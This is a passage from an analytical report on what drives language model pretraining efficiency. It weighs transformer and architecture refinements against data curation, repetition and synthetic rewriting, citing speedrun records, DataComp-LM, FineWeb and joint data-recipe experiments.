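The starting date also affects how much progress is credited to architecture. Patel and Han, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, credit model recipes with only 3.7× between 2019 and 2025, but their baseline is already a transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before the period they measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, after the transformer itself, contributed perhaps another 10×.

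The size of the gain also depends on the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 amounts to a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The baseline from May 2024 reproduces GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and takes 45 minutes. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) reports that by March 2026 contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

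Architecture accounts for a large part of this. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. The first eleven cut the time to 7.2 minutes, a factor of 6.25. Multiplying the speedups from the records labeled as architecture gives about 2.3×, compared with 1.4× for a new optimizer called Muon. The labels are rough, since one "architecture" record also doubled the learning rate. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach likewise finds that architecture is the largest category, but the changes he counts are refinements to the transformer, such as new activation functions and shortcuts between layers, and no record came from replacing it.

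Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes* reproduces the contest's rules, which forbid contestants to change the underlying stream of tokens but let them train on less of it. By early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, so much of the speedup came from learning more from each token.

Even the rule on content allows changes to which parts of the corpus the model sees. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a later change that feeds each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents at every step, so some of the later speedup may come from the data.

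Some of the gains carry over to larger models. When the organizers scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5× gain, compared with a speedup of roughly 3.5× over the baseline at the original size. The organizers expect some tricks not to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. Gundlach sees no innovation in the speedrun whose benefit depends strongly on scale, which fits his team's finding that most refinements to the transformer give a roughly constant gain.

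One variant of the contest fixes the architecture as well as the data. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), contestants may change the optimizer but not the network, dataset or batch size. The baseline already uses Muon and takes 3,325 steps. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best AI agent reduced this to 2,726, an 18 percent saving with no change to the architecture or data.

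### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

In image recognition, the transformer's advantage has been less durable. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn from data how they relate.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared vision transformers with ResNets, an established convolutional design. After pretraining on about 300 million labeled images, the transformers matched the ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute. When both were pretrained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the ResNets did better, so the assumption built into convolution helped only when data was scarce.

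But ResNets were already several years old. In 2023 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained NFNets, a newer convolutional family, on about four billion labeled images. The best model reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and the family matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets. The team did not train its own transformers for the comparison, so small differences mean little. Still, much of the earlier gap seems to have come from comparing an old convolutional design with a new transformer, rather than from the difference between convolution and attention.

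### Associative recall and hybrid designs

The evidence for attention is clearer in language. In the 2023 study *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models on the same corpus. Some used attention, and others replaced it with convolutions and gates that control what passes through. The best attention-free designs were up to 2.1 points worse in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

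Associative recall accounted for 82 percent of that gap. If a story introduces a Dr. Okafor and later mentions "Dr." again, a model with this skill looks back and predicts "Okafor". An attention model with 70 million parameters did better at it than an attention-free model with 1.4 billion. Attention can search earlier text by content, while a convolution gives each earlier position a weight that depends mainly on distance.

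Because the difference is concentrated in certain tokens, an average over all tokens hides it. This concentration also suggests that a small change could fix it, and in the same study, adding a small amount of selective attention closed 97.4 percent of the gap.

In larger experiments in 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba models, which have a fixed-size state, matched the transformer on many tasks but lagged on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt, much as expected from the copying bound. A hybrid with attention in only 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

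Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported a similar result in 2025 for Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The model combines full attention with a more efficient form that keeps a fixed-size state. Under the same training recipe, it outscored a version that used full attention throughout, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Developers tend to publish designs that beat their own baselines, so the reported gain in quality may be somewhat overstated. The gain in speed follows more directly from the design, because the model stores far less about the earlier text.

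Mixture-of-experts models also save compute, by sending each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Their parameter count can therefore grow without a matching rise in operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a constant efficiency gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute. It cites one estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20.

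These two estimates don't agree well, since the larger gain is at the smaller budget. In the reconstruction, replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000× and make mixture-of-experts, rather than rebalancing, the second-largest source of progress.

### Stability and the cost of large runs

A compute-equivalent gain may miss architecture's main contribution, which is making large training runs possible. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists several preconditions for scaling. The network must be numerically stable and must pass a useful training signal to most of its parameters. The optimizer must keep lowering the loss until the data or the architecture sets the limit, and the infrastructure must handle the size of the run.

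Gundlach and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their fits, SGD scaled about as well as AdamW, but it was noticeably less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale SGD-trained transformers at batch sizes above 128. Large runs need much larger batches to divide the work among thousands of chips, so the measured gain of 1.67× understates what a developer would lose by going back to SGD. The researchers make a similar point about newer forms of normalization, which save little compute but make training more reliable.

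This objection is compatible with a scale-dependent gain. If the old design stops improving before it reaches the target loss, no amount of extra compute will get it there, and the gain is infinite or undefined. The ablations couldn't detect such failures at large scale, because they compared very small models at a loss that every variant could reach. Someone would have to train large models without the stabilizing components to find out how many of them are necessary.

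The evidence on cost is harder to interpret. Gundlach estimates that cost savings that don't come from using fewer operations, such as those from better use of the chips, contributed only about 1.1× to the speedrun, though the baseline software was already highly optimized. For 2019 to 2024, he compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 with the cost of reproducing it and attributes about 2.25× to such savings, but the inputs are so uncertain that the true figure could be negligible.

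A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that the fraction of the chips' peak speed that large runs achieve varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Keeping that fraction steady was an achievement, mostly of software and engineering, because clusters grew enormously over the same period and chips in a larger cluster spend more time exchanging data.

The transformer's architecture does give it one speed advantage that a count of operations leaves out. An LSTM must process a text in order, because each state depends on the one before. During training, a transformer can process every position at once, so it can use many more processors in parallel. The same number of operations can therefore take much longer in an LSTM, and the transformer probably saved more in practice than the 77× figure at 2017 budgets.

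## Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep the architecture fixed

With architecture and compute held equal, training on the best public web corpus of 2024 gave a gain of roughly 6× to 11× over training on older ones. This is larger than the combined gain from all the transformer refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But the size of the gain depends on the tests used to measure it, and filtering the data can make the model worse when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

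### How developers build a web corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how the company Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots of the archive into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They tested each step by training 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data and random seed.

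The first step was to extract the text of each page from its HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these contain many menus and other boilerplate, and training on freshly extracted text gave a clearly better model. Basic filters then removed adult sites, pages in other languages and highly repetitive pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The team used a method called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them. The chance that two documents share a given fingerprint equals their similarity s, the fraction of their runs that they have in common. The team put the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8 and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

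1 − (1 − s^8)^14

or about 77 percent when s = 0.75 and 5 percent when s = 0.5.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better than deduplicating all the snapshots together. The combined procedure removed up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest snapshots and hardly improved the resulting models. In one snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted their older copies and left low-quality text behind.

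Heuristic filters remove documents using simple rules about their form. Penedo and colleagues compared better and worse text on over 50 statistics and chose three rules. One drops any document in which at most 12 percent of the lines end with punctuation. Together, the rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

Many developers then train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of good text, and keep only the highest-scoring documents. Finally, they mix the web text with other sources, such as code, books and Wikipedia. They may also remove hazardous text, mainly for safety.

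### DataComp and DataComp-LM

DataComp is a competition in which contestants all train the same model with the same code and compute, and may change only the dataset. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues started it in 2023 for models that match images with captions. From a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs they selected 1.4 billion, and the resulting model classified 79.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's CLIP, with the same architecture and training compute, reached 75.5 percent.

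Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, applied the design to language models. They supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their Core score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Each row below changes one part of the dataset:

| Change | Parameters | Core before | Core after |
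|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh text extraction instead of ready-made files | 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Classifier added to heuristic filters | 1.4 billion | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Better examples for the classifier | 6.9 billion | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Books, code and Wikipedia mixed into C4 | 1.4 billion | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| The same sources mixed into the best filtered corpus | 1.4 billion | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The better training examples for the classifier were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which replaced Wikipedia articles. At the smaller scale, this change made more difference than adding a classifier did. Mixing in traditional "high-quality" sources helped weak web corpora but hurt the best one, DCLM-Baseline.

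Li and colleagues compare their models with Meta's to show how much compute they saved. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on DCLM-Baseline plus code and mathematics, came within three points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute. An earlier run used 7 times less compute than Llama 2 7B and scored five points higher on MMLU, but only tied with it on the Core tasks. These comparisons aren't controlled, because Meta used its own training recipe.

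Gundlach and colleagues attribute a claimed tenfold gain to the study, but point out that most older web corpora lie within about 3× of one another in its experiments. Both figures can be right, as the Core scores from the fixed recipe show:

| Corpus | Core at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | Core at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 34.2 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 36.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 44.1 |

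If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, switching from C4 to RefinedWeb at the larger budget improves the score about as much as doubling the compute. Switching to DCLM-Baseline is equivalent to using about 6× the compute with RefinedWeb or 11× with C4. These are rough interpolations from two points per corpus, but they suggest that the older corpora were similar and DCLM-Baseline was well ahead. The 11× figure is close to the 12× that Patel and Han estimate for data improvements by another method.

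### Educational text and resemblance to the tests

Benchmarks, like a shared test set for loss, favor training text that resembles them, which may explain part of these gains. FineWeb-Edu is a good case to examine. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a classifier that needs less compute to imitate the grades, and kept the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that scored at least 3. With the same model and 350 billion training tokens, this filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent.

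The grading model had been told to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, which is what ARC tests. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web text. So the filter partly moved the model's ability from some kinds of text to others. A developer who wants a model to answer science questions still benefits, but the improvement is narrower than what extra compute would bring.

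The results in *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine English benchmarks. The average was 42.3 with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb. The two parts of ARC account for two thirds of Ultra-FineWeb's gain over FineWeb, and adding MMLU and OpenBookQA, another science test, brings the share to 90 percent. To choose examples for their classifier, Wang and colleagues added candidate texts to the last stage of a model's training and kept those that improved its performance. A corpus selected this way will tend to suit whatever tests guided the selection.

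Li and colleagues largely ruled out literal copies of test questions as the explanation for DCLM-Baseline's MMLU score. When they removed the overlaps they detected with MMLU and trained the model again, its score went from 51.8 to 52.7. Removing copies doesn't address the subtler objection that their best classifier favored text resembling answers to questions.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, and that small sets of excellent text lack the diversity needed for pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a finding that classifier-based filtering can improve benchmark scores without lowering loss on high-quality text. At least some of the measured gain therefore comes from training data that better matches the tests.

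Microsoft's Phi models took selection further by adding text that another model wrote in the style of a textbook. In 2023 Gunasekar and colleagues compared datasets on a model with 350 million parameters. The model levelled off at 12 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, when trained on unfiltered Python code. It reached 18 percent in fewer than half the steps with a filtered subset, and 20 percent with synthetic textbooks as well. A larger version rose from 29 to 51 percent after brief extra training on synthetic exercises in much the same format as the test. The team removed over 40 percent of the exercises because they resembled test problems, and the retrained model still did well, so near-copies can't explain the whole gain.

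But some of the Phi models' advantage on a popular arithmetic benchmark apparently didn't carry over even to very similar questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match the benchmark in style and difficulty, and Phi models of nearly every size did worse on these than on the originals.

### Diversity and robustness to new kinds of images

Data can also determine how well a model performs on inputs unlike those in the usual test. One version of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, matched an ordinary ImageNet classifier on ImageNet's photographs, with both reaching 76 percent accuracy. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, that version scored 60 percent and the ordinary classifier scored 25 percent.

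CLIP differed from the classifier in its use of captions, its training objective, and the number and variety of its training images. In 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated the effects of these differences. They recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet images and trained a CLIP-style model on the image-caption pairs. The model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. Models trained on a more varied web collection were more robust, even without captions. The researchers concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

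### Repeated data

A developer who runs out of suitable text can train on it again, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to measure what the extra passes are worth. They replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with an effective number:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are equivalent to one pass through 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to one pass through 10.5U. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) emphasizes that this equivalent amount has a limit, which here is 16U however long training lasts. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four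 epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than after one pass through 178 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the result as almost no harm up to about 4 epochs, useful gains up to about 16, and no gains after 40.

The formula can't represent overfitting, in which extra passes make the model worse. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of their comparable repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text. They instead estimate how much higher the loss is than with fresh text and equal compute, in bits per byte:

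ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = R·N/U

With the corpus and the number of epochs fixed, the penalty for repeating data is about 4.4 times as large for a model with four times as many parameters. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the corpus in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs barely changed.

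In the main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. These models had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not hold for much larger ones. The order of the text also mattered. Training on one piece of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though every token appeared equally often.

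### Training recipes for scarce data

How much a model can learn from a small corpus also depends on the recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3 percent and pretraining compute quadruples. To simulate a future in which text is the bottleneck, they limited the training data to 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. Models trained with the standard recipe soon overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

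Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training, solved this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with model size, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower limit of 3.27. Averaging the predictions of larger models reached a loss that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. Running many models takes a lot of compute, but distilling eight of them into one kept 83 percent of the benefit.

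The 5.17× gain is an estimate for infinite compute. Kim and colleagues predict that it will persist with larger corpora, but Olmo 3 trained on about 27,000 times as much text as they used, and nobody has tested the prediction near the scale of a commercial model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a milder change, randomly masking tokens during training, and estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. A study of historical progress would credit both gains to the model recipe, although both changes get more out of the same data.

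### Synthetic rewriting

Developers can also extend a corpus by having a language model rewrite its documents, for example as tutorials or as questions and answers. An early example, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on C4 and rewrites of it did better than models trained on twice as much real text.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained four models of the same size on the same number of tokens, using 10^22 FLOP each, and varied only the share of rewritten text. The rewrites came from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token collection described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). The model trained on 32 percent rewrites did best, with an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte over 16 kinds of text, compared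 with 1.061 for natural text alone.

A third of this improvement came from programming languages, on which the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The loss on C4 did not improve. SmolLM2, the model that generated the rewrites, was trained on better code than the natural corpus contained and with about ten times as much compute as the new models, so much of the improvement may be distillation.

Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and rewrote it with a model that was the same size as the final model and trained only on those tokens. The rewrites couldn't bring in knowledge from any other corpus, yet models trained with them beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Restating the same information in new forms seems to help by itself, if a developer has compute to spare.

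The effect of synthetic text depends heavily on its form and its share of the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster, and newly invented textbooks alone did notably worse, which suggests that Phi-style text works better as a supplement than as a replacement. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so ordinary filtering might have produced some of the same speedup.

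*RePro* (2025) compared rewriting low-quality pages with a stronger baseline, training longer on the best natural pages. With total compute held equal, including the compute used for rewriting, rewriting was more useful. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studied training when data is scarce. Using 32 rewrites per document was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data, and joining the rewrites into long documents raised this to 1.80 times.

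### Whether curation gains shrink with scale

In the DataComp-LM experiments, the benefit of filtering did not decline with scale. DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 grew from 7.4 points to 9.9 as compute rose about 24-fold, and corpora that did well with small models generally did well with larger ones. But the organizers enlarged the pool along with the model, so there was almost enough filtered text to train without repeating any. Filtering improves the text but leaves less of it, so it should become less useful once training has used all the good text, and these experiments barely tested that case.

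Mohri and colleagues ran the best test of the opposite situation. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, each of which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version for many epochs. For the smallest models, most of the filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. The tests included loss on FineWeb-Edu, which should favor filtered text, so low-quality web text in the test set can't explain the result.

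The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which those models had to repeat many times. The experiment therefore shows that discarded text can help a large model that has little else to learn from, but not that it is as good as the text the filter kept. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters, probably because it could still learn which words tend to occur together.

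The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises quickly as the pool grows. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb filters after about one epoch on the smallest pool, three on a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten on a pool of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would win at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested, and the estimate compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, which is weaker than DCLM-Baseline. Filtering still helps at current compute budgets, but the best filter probably becomes looser as compute grows faster than the supply of text.

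## Experiments that vary data and architecture together

Patel and Han trained old designs on new text and new designs on old text to find out how much of each gain remains when a developer changes both data and design. At their largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7, but the two together reduced it by far less than the product of these two factors.

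### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, to OLMo 2, and differ in optimizers, starting values, learning-rate schedules, position encodings, normalization and activation functions. The corpora range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

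The training budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and used held-out loss on the training corpus to find the best one. They then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

The gains of 12.0× and 3.7× apply at 10^19 FLOP. In logarithms, data accounts for about two thirds of the total. But Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 recipe and corpus:

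| Change | Gain per year | Compounded over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 12× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.6× |
| Both together | 1.57× | 15× |

If the gains were independent, the joint gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. The error range for the joint gain is 1.49× to 1.65× a year, which compounds to between 11× and 20×, well below 44×.

The two-thirds share therefore depends on the convention used to divide the joint gain. When both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92 percent of the joint gain in logarithms if it changes first, and 52 percent if the recipe changes first. In the first case, the new recipe adds only 1.25×. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives data 72 percent. Data gets at least half in every case, but the experiment doesn't determine its share more precisely.

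The shortfall also matters for estimates that multiply gains from separate studies. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 7.9× gain they measured for small models by 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers, and get 75.8×. If the gains from data and recipes overlap as much as in Patel and Han's experiment, the true total could be well below that.

### Why scores can add up when compute gains do not multiply

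Patel and Han nevertheless concluded that data and recipes work mostly independently. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each score is an overall average plus one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This formula explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores.

The two results are compatible, because a compute gain depends on how quickly scores rise with compute as well as on the scores themselves. These invented numbers show how:

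| Combination | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Points per tenfold compute | Gain over old recipe and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 7.5 | 1× |
| Old recipe, new data | 50 | 10 | 10× |
| New recipe, old data | 45 | 10 | 3.2× |
| New recipe, new data | 55 | 12.5 | 16× |

The scores are additive here. With either recipe, the new data adds 10 points at 10^19 FLOP and 7.5 points at 10^18 FLOP. But the separate compute gains multiply to 32×, twice the joint gain. The combined model scores 15 points higher than the old one and loses 12.5 points for each tenfold cut in compute, so a cut of only 1.2 powers of ten, or about 16×, lowers its score to the old model's 40. The separate compute gains would multiply to the joint gain if all four combinations gained the same number of points per tenfold increase in compute.

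A real overlap between data and recipes could also contribute, and 88 percent is weaker evidence against such an overlap than it seems. An additive formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the invented scores used earlier to illustrate dividing credit (40, 45, 52 and 65), even though 8 of the 25 points of improvement appear only when the new data and new design are combined.

Patel and Han's grid also had only one training run per combination, so some of the remaining 12 percent is noise. On the other hand, the formula has twelve adjustable effects for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The grid rules out a large dependence of data gains on the recipe across most combinations, but not a substantial one when the newest recipe is used with the newest corpus.

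A smaller experiment found little interaction between data and architecture. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares an ordinary architecture with a modified one, Untied-Grow, on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Untied-Grow's scaling exponent was higher by 0.0055 on FineWeb and 0.0051 on FineWeb-Edu, so each tenfold increase in compute raises its advantage by roughly 12 percent on FineWeb and 11 percent on FineWeb-Edu. However, FineWeb-Edu is a filtered part of FineWeb, and an architecture's advantage might vary more between less similar corpora.

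### What the grid leaves out

The largest compute budget in Patel and Han's experiment is about 100,000 times smaller than Olmo 3's pretraining budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains that much text without repetition, so the 12.0× gain comes from the content of the newer corpora, not their greater size.

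Larger budgets could change the result in either direction. OpenWebText would run out, which would favor newer and larger corpora. But Patel and Han also suspect that large models benefit less from strict filtering, because they have spare capacity and need more text than a strict filter leaves. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues, in which unfiltered text eventually gave better results, support that suspicion.

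Some recipe improvements, such as the extra normalization in OLMo 2, also matter mainly at large scale or with long texts. Others reduce the resources needed to run a finished model, which a measure of training compute doesn't capture. This may help explain why the joint gain of 1.57× a year is so far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3×. Over six years, these rates compound to 15× and about 730×.

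Tuning is another source of error, especially for the recipes. Patel and Han tested learning rates at five combinations of model size and data ratio, then fitted a formula to the best rates. For OLMo 2, they used Ai2's published settings for small models. They expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) support this concern in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They drew training settings at random for transformers of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Patel and Han's models had roughly 30 to 290 million parameters, so at least the smaller ones were probably sensitive to settings that nobody tuned.

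The choice of benchmarks affects the results for both architecture and data. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from EleutherAI, scored below GPT-2's on the benchmarks but had lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on the Pile scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, and much of this text probably does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. These benchmarks suit Ultra-FineWeb, but a programming test would favor different data.

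Patel and Han stress that choosing a different recipe or corpus for each year would change the gains. Most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment measures how much developers gained by choosing better from a limited stock of web pages. It doesn't test new sources, expert-written text or synthetic data.

### How training loss translates into test performance

Architecture could affect a model's abilities by lowering the compute needed to reach a given loss, or by changing what the model can do at that loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training.

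They trained a transformer of the Llama 3 type with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million. Each trained separately on FineWeb-Edu, on C4 and on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The team also varied the models' size and training settings and added published models. For every checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on benchmark questions, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer. The relationship followed a curve known as a shifted power law:

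L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text and L_test are the two losses, E_text and E_test are their irreducible parts for a given training corpus, and K and κ are fitted constants. This form follows from ordinary scaling laws. If the avoidable loss on text falls as C^(−a) and the avoidable loss on the test falls as C^(−b), then eliminating C makes the avoidable test loss proportional to the avoidable text loss raised to the power κ = b/a.

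Changing the training corpus moved the models to a clearly different curve. Changing the architecture moved them only slightly, and changing the model size, the context length or the optimizer settings had almost no effect. A comparison after about 8 billion training tokens gives an idea of the sizes:

| Training corpus | Model | Loss on that corpus | Average loss on five benchmarks | Loss on MMLU |
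|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Transformer | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

Switching architectures changes the average benchmark loss by at most 0.16, while switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raises it by 0.74 for the transformer and 0.87 for Mamba. Most of that increase comes from MMLU.

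Models trained on the Pile and on C4 had similar average benchmark scores, but the Pile models did better on MMLU, and the C4 models did better at choosing plausible endings and at everyday physical reasoning. The Pile models also had the lowest loss on their own corpus, but they did not do best on the benchmarks.

These results compare models at equal loss and leave out the compute needed to reach it, so they don't show that architecture hardly matters, as they are sometimes taken to. An architecture could need 29 times as much compute as another, as the LSTM did in one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, and still lie on the same curve. A better corpus changes the curve itself, whereas a better architecture, with the data fixed, takes a model further along the curve for the same compute.

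Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose data for its effect on test performance and architecture for efficiency. Lourie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to where a transformer applies normalization. Models that normalize before each operation had the same relationship between loss and accuracy as models that normalize after it, so the researchers could compare the two designs by how efficiently each reaches a given loss. They warn that this shortcut fails when the data changes.

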